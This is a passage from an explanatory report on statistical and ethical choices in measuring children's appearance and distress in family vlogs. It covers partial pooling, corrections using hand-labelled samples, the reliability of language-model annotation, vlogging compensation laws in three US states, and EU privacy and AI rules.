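The paper names partial aggregation without giving a procedure for it. Several fit the description, but they solve different problems, so most projects will need more than one.

### Partial pooling

Two channels each have 30% of their videos flagged, while the average across all channels is 10%. One channel has 10 videos and the other has 400. Reporting 30% for both ignores that three flags in ten videos could easily be luck, but reporting the 10% average for both ignores the larger channel's 120 flags.

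Partial pooling estimates each channel's rate from its own data and the overall average, weighted by how much data the channel has:

estimate = w × (channel's rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate)

To find the best weight w, compare how wrong each ingredient is likely to be. The channel's own rate varies by luck, with a variance of σ²/n, where n is its number of videos and σ² is the variance for a single video. The overall rate has almost no such error if there are many channels, but it misses whatever makes this channel different. If channels' long-run rates have a standard deviation of τ, that adds a variance of τ². The expected squared error of the estimate is therefore

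w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With an overall rate of 10%, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If τ is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, channels with 30% of their videos flagged get these estimates:

| Videos | Flagged | Weight on the channel's own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 15% | 13% |
| 40 | 12 | 42% | 18% |
| 100 | 30 | 64% | 23% |
| 400 | 120 | 88% | 28% |

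The small channel's estimate moves most of the way to the average because ten videos are weak evidence. A channel with a long-run flag rate of 10% has about a 7% chance of getting three or more flags in ten videos, so about seven in every 100 such channels would reach that count by chance. Ranking channels by their raw rates would put many of those seven near the top.

An analyst can estimate τ from the data. If many channels have 100 videos each and their flag rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the total variance is 0.0025. Luck accounts for 0.09/100 = 0.0009 of that, which leaves 0.0016, and the square root gives a τ of 0.04, or 4 points. The estimate needs a fair number of channels, because with only four, as in the Dutch project, the same calculation could easily give anything from zero to about 8 points.

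#### What partial pooling can hide

An exceptional small channel will look ordinary. If all ten of its videos were flagged, the formula would still estimate its rate at only 24%, even though a channel with that rate would almost never get ten flags out of ten. The estimate is so low because a τ of 4 points implies that channels with very high rates barely exist. If a few do exist, the method will be most wrong about the channels an inspector most needs to find. Publishing the raw count next to the estimate and having somebody watch the ten videos would help identify them.

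The choice of average also matters. The estimate for a small channel that makes only pranks should move towards the average for pranks, since the average for all family videos would make the channel look calmer than it probably is.

Partial pooling doesn't correct the detector's errors. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 28.7% of Channel B's videos, but the true rate of distress was 5%. With 400 videos and the numbers above, partial pooling would lower the estimate only to about 26%. An analyst should therefore correct the detector's errors first, using separate error rates for pranks and everyday videos, and then pool. Correction makes each channel's estimate noisier, so the pooling step needs a larger σ².

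### Correcting a total with a hand-labelled sample

To remove the detector's errors from a total, researchers can label a random sample by hand and measure how far off the detector is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for this, which survey statisticians have long known as the difference estimator:

corrected rate = (share flagged in the whole collection) − (share flagged in the sample − share of true cases in the sample)

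Suppose the detector flags 28.7% of a collection of 10,000 videos with the same mix as channel B. People watch a random sample of 200. The detector flags 58 of these (29%), but people find distress in 10 (5%). The detector's figure is 24 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for the collection is 28.7% − 24% = 4.7%.

This correction requires only the net error, not the separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate used in the section on averages.

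#### When the detector isn't worth using

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the flags / N)

where n is the number of hand-labelled videos and N is the size of the collection. If the detector caught 8 of the 10 true cases in the sample, it also raised 50 false alarms and missed two cases. The margin is then about 6.3 points, so the range runs from below zero to 11%. Using only the 200 hand labels gives 5%, with a margin of 3 points. In this example, the analyst would do better to ignore the detector.

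As a rough rule, the correction helps with a rare label only if the detector makes fewer mistakes than there are true cases. Here the detector made 52 mistakes, and there were 10 true cases.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the detector, from not at all to fully. In the distress example, the best setting gives a margin of 2.9 points instead of 3. The 10,000 automated scores then narrow the margin about as much as labelling another 14 videos by hand would.

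The method is much more useful for estimating the share of videos that show a child. Suppose that share is 60% and the detector is wrong about 4% of videos, with as many misses as false alarms. Adding the detector to 200 hand labels cuts the margin of error from 6.8 points to 2.9. Without the detector, people would have to label more than a thousand videos to get that precision.

#### Conditions

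The analyst has to draw the sample at random from the collection they want to describe. Labelling the 200 most popular videos would correct the total only for popular videos.

The detector also must not have been trained on the labelled videos, because it would make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest. This is a problem for a team that has only one labelled sample and needs it for training too. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) propose training several models, each on most of the sample, and measuring each model's errors on the part it hasn't seen. They found that this gives more precise results than setting aside part of the sample for training.

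*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which extends the idea to questions about relationships, such as whether distress is more common in videos with more views. The method gives every video a corrected score. For an unlabelled video, the score is the predicted probability of distress. For a labelled video, the analyst subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by the probability that the video would be chosen for labelling, and adds the result to the prediction.

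For example, flagged pranks might have a predicted probability of distress of 0.14, and people might label one in ten of them. A labelled prank with distress gets 0.14 + 0.86/0.1 = 8.74, and one without gets 0.14 − 0.14/0.1 = −1.26. A score of 8.74 doesn't describe a child, but the scores average out to the right answer because each labelled video stands in for ten. The researchers can also label a larger share of pranks than of breakfasts, as long as every video has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

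In tests on 18 labelling tasks, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It assumes that the whole collection is available from the start, so it suits a year of past videos better than a stream of new uploads. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both methods: dsl for R and ppi_py for Python.

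#### When people get the labels wrong

These corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, consider a more realistic case in which two people label each video in the sample and an expert reviews only some of the videos. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the two people's labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the software's.

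The expert can review most of the disagreements and fewer of the agreements, but must see some of both. Checking some agreements makes sense for staged fear because a good performance can fool both people. In experiments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the ordinary labels contained useful information.

Chew and Williams caution that, for subjective labels, the result estimates what the expert would have decided about every item, which may not be the objective truth. If the expert can't tell from the video whether a child was frightened, the corrected total has the same limitation.

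### Tests of labelling by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text and images, often because a model agrees well with people on a test set. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation to show why this agreement isn't enough. A drug increases the risk of a side effect, and three imaginary annotators search 10,000 patients' notes for mentions of the side effect. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale Yang and Wang used.

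| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the result closest to the truth because its mistakes don't depend on who took the drug. The other two have differential error, meaning that their error rates differ between groups, as when a detector raises more false alarms for pranks than for other content.

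The same thing happens with real data. Yang and Wang had eight language models score essays from a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 pupils. Human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44. All eight models' scores also showed that the lessons helped, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the graders on individual essays didn't come closest to their estimate of the effect. In a second reanalysis, results from some models reproduced the original finding that Russian state television tends to credit officials with good economic news, while results from others suggested that it tends to blame them for bad news.

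Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, ran the largest test of this kind. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels about 31% of the time. When the human labels showed no significant difference between groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases. When the human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

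The 31% makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Many of the disagreements involve results close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can turn a "yes" into a "no". The models are also well behind those of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But high accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions in the tests. On one task, a model with an excellent F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

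Researchers can also easily abuse their freedom to choose a model and a prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

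#### Do the corrections help?

Design-based supervised learning and a similar correction performed less well than the theory might suggest. They greatly reduced false discoveries but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than simply mixing human and model labels did. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, at about 20%.

This fits the distress example, in which the detector added almost nothing to the hand labels. However, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites evidence that combining model labels with human ones can be more precise than using the human ones alone, especially when the model is reliable. These findings can both hold because the benefit depends on the quality of the labels. A team can check whether combining labels helps in its own project by calculating both margins of error, as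 above.

The same paper suggests that experts label 5% to 10% of a collection. This rule works poorly for very small or very large collections, because precision depends mostly on how many items people label. Five percent of 1,000 videos is 50, which is rarely enough, while 5% of a million is 50,000, far more than most projects need.

A team can also keep a model's probabilities instead of only its labels. If a model gives "fear" a probability of 0.51 for one clip and 0.99 for another, recording "fear" for both loses that difference. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the choice between probabilities and labels can affect how precise the corrected result is.

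#### Using several models instead of people

Checking one model against another is a risky substitute for human labels. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn that models often share training data and design, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. For example, five models trained on observers' labels of posed faces may well all label a staged scream as fear.

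*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a way to correct for errors using at least three imperfect labels for each item. Without any labels known to be right, a method like this depends on an assumption about how the errors are related. For staged fear, that assumption would be hard to defend unless some people watched the videos.

### Estimating shares without classifying single cases

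Most classifiers are designed to classify single items well, and this can make them bad at estimating totals. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, give the example of a spam filter. People mind losing an important email more than seeing some spam, so developers make filters cautious. The share of your email that lands in the spam folder is therefore a biased estimate of the share that is spam.

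Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, avoid the problem by estimating the shares directly. A simplified example with transcripts of family videos shows how this works:

1. People label some of the transcripts. The word "stop" appears in 60% of those from videos with distress and 10% of those from other videos.
2. In the full collection, "stop" appears in 15% of transcripts.
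3. If p is the share of videos with distress, then 0.60p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.15, so p is 10%.

Nobody has to decide whether any particular unlabelled video shows distress. With one word and two categories, the equation is the same one that corrects for a detector's errors, with the word "stop" as the detector. The full method uses many words and can handle more categories. It takes about 16 words at a time, counts how often each combination of present and absent words occurs, finds the category shares that best fit these counts, and averages the results over many random sets of words.

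An important advantage is that the labelled transcripts don't need to have the same share of distress as the full collection. A team could label January's videos and use those labels to estimate the share in June, as long as people in each kind of video still talk as they did in January.

The method fails when that condition doesn't hold. If shouting "stop" becomes a running joke in pranks, the share of videos without distress that contain the word might rise from 10% to 15%. If 10% of all the videos actually show distress, "stop" would appear in 19.5% of transcripts, and the method would estimate that 19% of the videos show distress. The method also does badly when the categories use similar words, just as the earlier correction does when a detector flags cases and non-cases at similar rates. Both problems get worse when the shares in the labelled set are very different from those in the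 full collection.

Jerzak and colleagues improved the method by choosing features that separate the categories better and prioritising labelled documents that resemble the unlabelled ones. Across 73 collections of text, this reduced the average error by 34% in their most realistic test. The method still fails if all the relevant language in a category disappears, and it still needs clear categories and careful labelling. If language is changing quickly, they advise labelling some newer documents.

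Direct estimation preserves the pattern but provides no information about single cases. It might show that distress has doubled across a genre, but an inspector would need another method to find the families concerned.

### What people should watch for themselves

#### Unclear cases

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" category so that software doesn't force a definite state onto an ambiguous scene. The category also helps human annotators, who often can't tell whether a child knew about a prank.

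The analyst then has to decide how to count the unclear videos. If annotators find distress in 5 of 100 pranks, no distress in 75, and can't tell in the other 20, the true share is between 5% and 25%. Dropping the unclear videos gives 5 of 80, or about 6%, but assumes that distress is as common in them as in the clear ones. Reporting the range is less precise but avoids that assumption.

Unclear cases can also reveal a problem with the definition. Dell and Rambachan argue that checking is still useful when annotators disagree, because the disagreement shows where a definition or procedure needs refining. For example, "distress" might be split into two labels, "the child cries or asks someone to stop" and "the child is still upset a minute later". People could judge both from a video without knowing what the child felt.

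#### Outliers and typical cases

Watching the most extreme cases is the best way to find serious harm that an average would hide. These cases should include channels with very high raw rates, especially small channels whose estimates partial pooling has lowered the most. Reviewers should also watch typical cases, because extreme ones are a poor guide to what a pooled figure usually means. If most of the flagged videos show children on roller coasters, for example, the figure should be renamed to reflect that.

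Martinez Pandiani and colleagues recommend human review for detections near the threshold. This catches uncertain classifications but will miss mistakes made with high confidence. A convincing staged scream might score 0.95 against a threshold of 0.5, so reviewers also need to check a random selection of high scores.

Videos that people choose because they look interesting should stay out of the sample used to correct the total. If 5% of all videos are disturbing, adding the ten most disturbing ones to a random sample of 200 would roughly double the estimated share.

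### Starting with coarse units

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues also recommend that researchers begin with thumbnails and move to individual frames only if the question requires it. Thumbnails take little effort to check but are easy to misread, because creators choose them to attract viewers. A terrified face may be the most heavily staged moment of the video, and a video with real distress may have a cheerful thumbnail.

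A second, random selection can deal with both problems. Imagine 1,000 videos, of which 150 have a frightened child in the thumbnail. The team examines all 150 in detail, along with a random 85 of the remaining 850:

| Thumbnail | Videos | Examined in detail | Distress found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened child | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Anything else | 850 | 85 | 3 | 30 |

Each of the three cases in the second row stands for ten videos, so together they represent about 30, which brings the estimate for the whole collection to 60 videos, or 6%. Following up only the suspicious thumbnails would have found half of them. The estimate of 30 is rough, since three cases among 85 videos are compatible with anything from about 6 to 85 in the full 850. Examining more videos with unremarkable thumbnails would make the total more precise.

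At 600 frames a video, the software would score about 141,000 frames instead of 600,000. The team would also have watched 33 confirmed cases closely enough to describe what happened in them. A single pass over every frame wouldn't produce those descriptions.

### Matching the method to the claim

The right combination of methods depends mainly on whom or what the claim is about. A regulator may need methods from several rows of this table for one investigation, for example to show that a problem is common in a genre and then to decide which channels to visit.

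| Claim about | Unit | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Whole events, with what happened before and after | People watch the videos and look for evidence outside them; scores only help decide what to watch first | Treating a performance, or a pattern in a group, as a fact about this person |
| One channel | Videos, grouped by type | Correct the detector's errors for each type, then pool partially towards similar channels; publish the raw counts too | Mistaking luck for a pattern, or hiding a small channel that really is exceptional |
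| A genre | Videos or channels, drawn at random | Correct the total with a hand-labelled sample; watch outliers and typical cases | Treating popular channels as typical, or different kinds of video as comparable |
| A platform | Posts or views, with a known total | Correct the total with a random sample, or estimate shares directly; add new labels as language changes | Missing a harm that comes from how the platform combines or recommends posts |

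## How does the choice of unit affect the people recorded?

A method can suit a claim well and still intrude too much on the people in the videos. Scoring every second of a video gives a better figure than scoring its thumbnail, but software then inspects a child hundreds of times. The children in family vlogs can't consent to this or withdraw from the study.

### One family or many

The Dutch team chose four channels as a compromise between scrutinising one family and screening them all. Suppose each of the 40 channels in the invented genre publishes 20 ten-minute videos a year. At one frame per second, the software scores 12,000 frames in a study of one channel and 480,000 in a study of all 40. The broad study has limited benefit for the children on the first channel. The software still scores 12,000 frames of their home, though readers no longer take the result to be about them.

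Researchers can reduce the burden on each family by spreading the same 12,000 frames over all 40 channels, which leaves 300 per channel. This also makes estimates for the genre more reliable, since frames from one channel resemble each other. Estimates for any one channel become less precise, and a share of 25% would have a margin of error of about five points. Spreading the frames also adds 39 more families to the study, and they may never learn that they were part of it.

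The children on the Dutch team's four channels may still be recognisable, even though the team plans to leave out the channels' names. The team chose the channels by engagement, and view counts are public, so someone who follows Dutch family vlogs could probably guess which four they are. A single total for all four would reveal less about each family but would also hide any differences between the families.

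### Six hundred judgments or one

Inferential density is the number of automated judgments made about one person. If software samples one frame per second from a ten-minute video and makes one judgment per frame, it makes 600 judgments, compared with one if it analyzes only the thumbnail.

The number of scores for each child depends on how often that child appears. In the invented vlog from the first section, the elder sibling is in 140 of the 600 frames and the younger is in 20. A recogniser that scores seven emotions in each frame would produce 980 scores for the elder and 140 for the younger. From a thumbnail, it would produce at most seven for each child.

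More judgments also mean more chances to be wrong about the same child. If a detector wrongly finds distress in 5% of frames and the elder sibling is never distressed, it will still label this child as distressed in seven frames on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false label would be over 99.9%, compared with 5% for a single thumbnail. The real chance is lower because errors, like bath photographs, tend to come in runs. But a run of false labels may look more convincing than a single one.

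Martinez Pandiani and colleagues recommend asking whether finer units would change the claim or only make it more precise. Thumbnails are too coarse for a claim about working time, because a child can be in most of a video without being in its thumbnail. But the software may not need to judge every second. With a random sample of 1,200 of a channel's 12,000 frames, a team could estimate a share of 25% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

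The number of judgments is only a rough guide to harm. A program that labels 600 frames "child present", adds up the labels and deletes them probably does a child little harm. One label of "distressed" could do more if it ends up in a newspaper next to the child's name. Harm also depends on where the software runs, because sending frames to a company's hosted model gives that company pictures of the children. The team therefore decided to use only models on local servers.

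### Which sibling works most?

Siblings are the hard case because the least intrusive measurement, which checks only whether any child is in the frame, doesn't show how the work is divided between them. In the invented vlog, the elder appears seven times as often as the younger, and the software reports a child in 150 frames, or 25%. It would report the same total if they shared the work equally, each appearing in 80 frames, 10 of them together.

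To tell the siblings apart automatically, a program typically converts each face into a numerical code, compares the codes across frames and videos, and groups those that match. The researchers would have had to build and store a collection of children's faces, and they decided that claims about child labour didn't justify this.

The argument against reporting one figure for "any child" is that individual children do the labour. If one sibling does most of the work on a channel, the figure hides the child whom the research is meant to protect. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues acknowledge that leaving identities out obscures differences between siblings, and that identifying each child would give the evidence more weight in a debate about labour regulation.

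At least two options lie between these positions. The first is to count how many children are in each frame, which the team's software could do because it already labels every person it detects. In the invented vlog, 10 of the 150 frames contain both siblings, which makes 160 appearances. If no other children appear in the video, the sibling who appears more often must be in at least half of those, or 80 frames (13%), and at most 150 (25%). This range includes the true figure of 140 and can be calculated without identifying either child.

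The second option is to keep a tally by hand. The team already planned to check 5,000 frames, and the checkers could note "elder" or "younger" without storing a face. With 400 randomly chosen frames from a channel, they could estimate the elder's share of 23% to within about four points. Someone would still be counting a particular child's appearances, but a stolen tally could not be used to recognise that child elsewhere.

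### Labels that fix a child's story

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call it "narrative fixing" when other people's labels settle who somebody is. For example, a child screams for a few seconds in a prank, software records "distress", and a report describes the child as exploited. The child may remember the day differently, but the record doesn't change. The paper warns against presenting a distress score with 80% confidence as a definite case of neglect, because that could bring the authorities to a family that has done nothing wrong.

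Positive labels can also entrench one account of a person's life. Someone who was filmed as a child and later describes that childhood as unhappy might have to dispute a dataset in which 90% of their frames are labeled "happy".

The risk to the people recorded depends on the unit. Reporting that software found distress in 40 of one girl's videos makes a definite claim about her, while reporting that it found distress in 5% of Dutch family vlogs makes no definite claim about any child. The claim about the girl could be more useful if she is in trouble, so a person should watch the videos before anyone repeats it.

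Researchers who keep records so that they can split their results later create the same risk, because anyone who obtains the records can look up a family. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues mention possible misuse by health insurers and by people who harass parents, but they don't cite cases of either. They also worry that a list of sensitive scenes would help people find those scenes. They plan to delete their data as soon as they have the results and to publish no screenshots.

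Deleting the frames promptly conflicts with the paper's own advice to keep the ability to split results. A team could partly meet both aims by deleting the frames but keeping a small table, such as the number of prank and everyday videos on each channel and the share of frames with a child in each kind of video. The table would be enough to redo the comparison between genres, but not to investigate a difference nobody had anticipated.

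### Families who coach smiles

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues suggest that if software scores smiles, parents might get their children to exaggerate their happiness so that the family scores well. The paper offers no data on whether any family has done this. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Affective AI Safety* that people police their own emotions when systems detect them, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't study families.

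The idea is plausible, since staff at the Beijing office mentioned earlier had to smile to open a door. But parents would have to know about the score and benefit from it. A one-off study of last year's videos that names no channels gives them little reason to change anything. They would have a much better reason if a regulator or platform scored channels every month and acted on the results. The unit would then affect what they coached, because a score based on thumbnails requires only one good smile per video, while a score based on every frame would reward a child for smiling all day.

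Researchers could test this by comparing smiles before and after the announcement of such a score, on channels it covers and on similar channels it doesn't.

### Thirty percent of what?

Lawmakers have to choose units as well. Illinois, Minnesota and California require vloggers to put money aside for children who appear in their videos, and all three states use a threshold of 30% of the content. The Illinois General Assembly's *Minors featured in vlogs* (2024), the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Compensation for Internet Content Creation* and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 764* (2024) set out the rules:

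| | Illinois | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Under 16 | Under 18, but under-14s may not do this work | Under 18 |
| Period | 30 days | 30 days | One month |
| What must reach 30% | One child's share of the time | The share of the time with any child | One child's share of the time |
| Minimum earnings | The platform's threshold for payment, or 10 cents a view | The platform's threshold for payment, or 1 cent a view | As in Illinois, plus $1,250 in the month |

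Suppose a family publishes ten ten-minute videos in a month, and their child appears for one minute in each of four of them. The child is in 40% of the videos but only 4% of the running time. All three laws measure time, so the child falls far short of the threshold. If they counted videos, the child would pass it.

People who describe the law easily mix up the two. A Minnesota House summary refers to minors who appear in at least 30% of a creator's videos, and the Star Tribune's *New Minnesota law regulates role of minors in social media content* refers to 30% of posts. A parent relying on either would wrongly conclude that the child in this example qualifies.

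A face detector could get the answer wrong too, because the laws also count time when someone is talking about the child. If the parents spend another 26 minutes of those videos talking about the child while the child is off screen, the total is 30 minutes and the child reaches the threshold, but the detector would still report 4%.

The laws also leave some room for argument about how to combine videos, because they define the percentage within a single "video segment". If a two-minute clip shows a child throughout and an 18-minute video doesn't show the child at all, the child is in 10% of the total running time, but the average of the two videos' percentages is 50%. California's law also covers photographs, which have no running time.

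#### Siblings in the three laws

If two siblings, aged 14 and 15, each appear alone for 20% of the month's running time, neither reaches the 30% threshold in Illinois or California. Minnesota counts the time with any child on screen, which is 40%, so both count as working there. A large family in Illinois could therefore stay below the threshold by dividing the screen time among its children, even if a child is always on screen.

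Minnesota changes the unit again for children under 14. If a creator features one, the child is entitled to all the proceeds of the content they appear in, minus anything owed to another child. The wording is unclear about whether the 30% threshold applies to this payment. If it doesn't, a ten-year-old who appears for one minute of a ten-minute video could be owed everything the video earns.

When more than one sibling qualifies, all three states divide the children's share of a video equally among the qualifying children in it, whatever their screen time. FindLaw's *Minor engaged in the work of vlogging; trust fund* reproduces the Illinois rule. If one child is on screen for 60% of a video and another for 30%, they receive the same amount. This is simple to calculate and may prevent disputes over seconds of screen time, but it has the same drawback as the Dutch team's measure, because the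 total hides how much more one child worked than another.

These rules determine how intrusive a check on a vlogger has to be. To check on-screen time in Minnesota, an inspector only needs to measure how long at least one child is on screen. In Illinois and California, the inspector also has to tell the children apart if there is more than one and that figure reaches 30%. This often isn't necessary, because if children are on screen for only 25% of the time, no single child can be on screen for 30%.

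Even then, nobody needs face recognition. All three laws require the vlogger to keep records of the minutes in which children feature, and the parents already know which child is which. But the parents have a reason to undercount the minutes, so an inspector would want to compare some of the records with the videos.

### What European law requires

#### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to research on people in public videos. Several of its requirements are relevant to the choice of unit, though it doesn't specify which unit to use.

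Fairness means researchers may not use personal data in ways that discriminate unlawfully, exploit people or harm them without justification. According to Martinez Pandiani and colleagues, researchers should ask whether their goal is legitimate, whether they need the technology to reach it, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the people recorded would bear a disproportionate burden. The answers may show that they should abandon the project.

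Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, published as a draft for consultation in April 2026, apply this to research. Under the draft, scientists should use anonymised data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary and proportionate.

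How much data a researcher may use therefore depends on what they want to show. They don't need to identify siblings to report that children are on screen for a quarter of the time. They might need to if they want to report that the elder sibling works seven times as much as the younger, but they would first have to explain why counting by hand wouldn't be enough.

Separating siblings by their faces is also subject to stricter rules. The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category when someone uses it to identify a person, and in principle forbids that use. It makes exceptions for research with suitable safeguards and for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The European Data Protection Board gives social media as an example of the second exception, but this exception fits family vlogs poorly because parents, rather than the child, usually publish the videos.

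Researchers must carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks and safeguards, when their plans are likely to put people at high risk. For example, European regulators consider it high-risk to use new technology on sensitive data about vulnerable people. Researchers must also review the assessment as the project goes on.

The size of the sample can also affect people's rights. Someone can ask researchers to erase their data, but the researchers can refuse if erasure would seriously impair the study. Removing one channel of four would lose a quarter of the sample, so a family in a study that small may find it harder to have its data erased than a family in a study of 400 channels. But researchers can easily write to four families, whereas with 400 they might argue that informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, which is an exception to the duty to inform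 people.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Software that looks for anger in the text of tweets is therefore outside the definition. The Act treats emotion recognition in three ways, and not all of the rules apply yet:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
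| A duty to inform people when a system is used on them | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for other emotion recognition, such as risk management and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |

The dates for the first and third rules come from the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which includes the delay the EU agreed this year. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay didn't change the general start date for the transparency duties. So in December 2026, a company may still use software to score emotions in family vlogs, as long as it informs the people concerned and complies with the GDPR.

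The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that builds its own recogniser could rely on this exemption, but one that uses a commercial product may not be able to, and a journalist would have an even weaker case. The Act's workplace ban might also apply to anyone who scores children's emotions as evidence about child labour, because if the filming is work, the home might count as a workplace.

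Nudity detectors fall outside these rules because they don't infer emotions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on certain AI systems that generate or alter sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban doesn't cover detecting such images.

### The case for not measuring

Perhaps nobody should make these measurements. People who grew up in family vlogs can describe what it was like, and a lawmaker who believes them doesn't need to know how many frames they appeared in. On this view, scoring the children's faces repeats the intrusion the research is meant to expose. The researchers may also gain grants and a reputation from the footage, much as the parents gain income.

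Martinez Pandiani and colleagues agree that testimony should often be enough to justify restricting or abolishing a practice, and that researchers should sometimes refuse to use an intrusive technology whatever the safeguards. They also worry that using emotion recognition in research could make it seem more acceptable elsewhere. But they make the pragmatic point that, under current EU policy, institutions often respond to a harm only once somebody has turned it into data, and that figures make demands for accountability harder to dismiss. They don't defend this situation, and they support refusing to measure when that is the right decision.

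Testimony can show that a harm occurs and how serious it is, but not how common it is. Platforms also have to consider how common a harm is when they assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. Toddlers can't testify, and adults who speak out about their childhoods may have had worse experiences than those who don't.

But lawmakers don't always need a count. The Dutch cabinet proposed its ban in June 2026, when the vlog project had published no figures, though the cabinet may have relied on figures from elsewhere. A ban on using children in videos made for income also needs much less measurement than a law that sets their pay by their time on screen. Minnesota law lets people aged 13 or older, including adults, demand that a creator remove content in which they appear as a child, which requires no measurement.

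The pragmatic reply is also much stronger for presence than for emotion. A count of minutes can show whether a child has reached the threshold in Illinois. None of the three state laws mentions what a child feels, so a fear score couldn't affect whether a child qualifies or how much the child is paid. Emotion scores are also less reliable, and the AI Act places extra duties on those who produce them. This makes it hard to justify using emotion recognition on children to support this kind of law.
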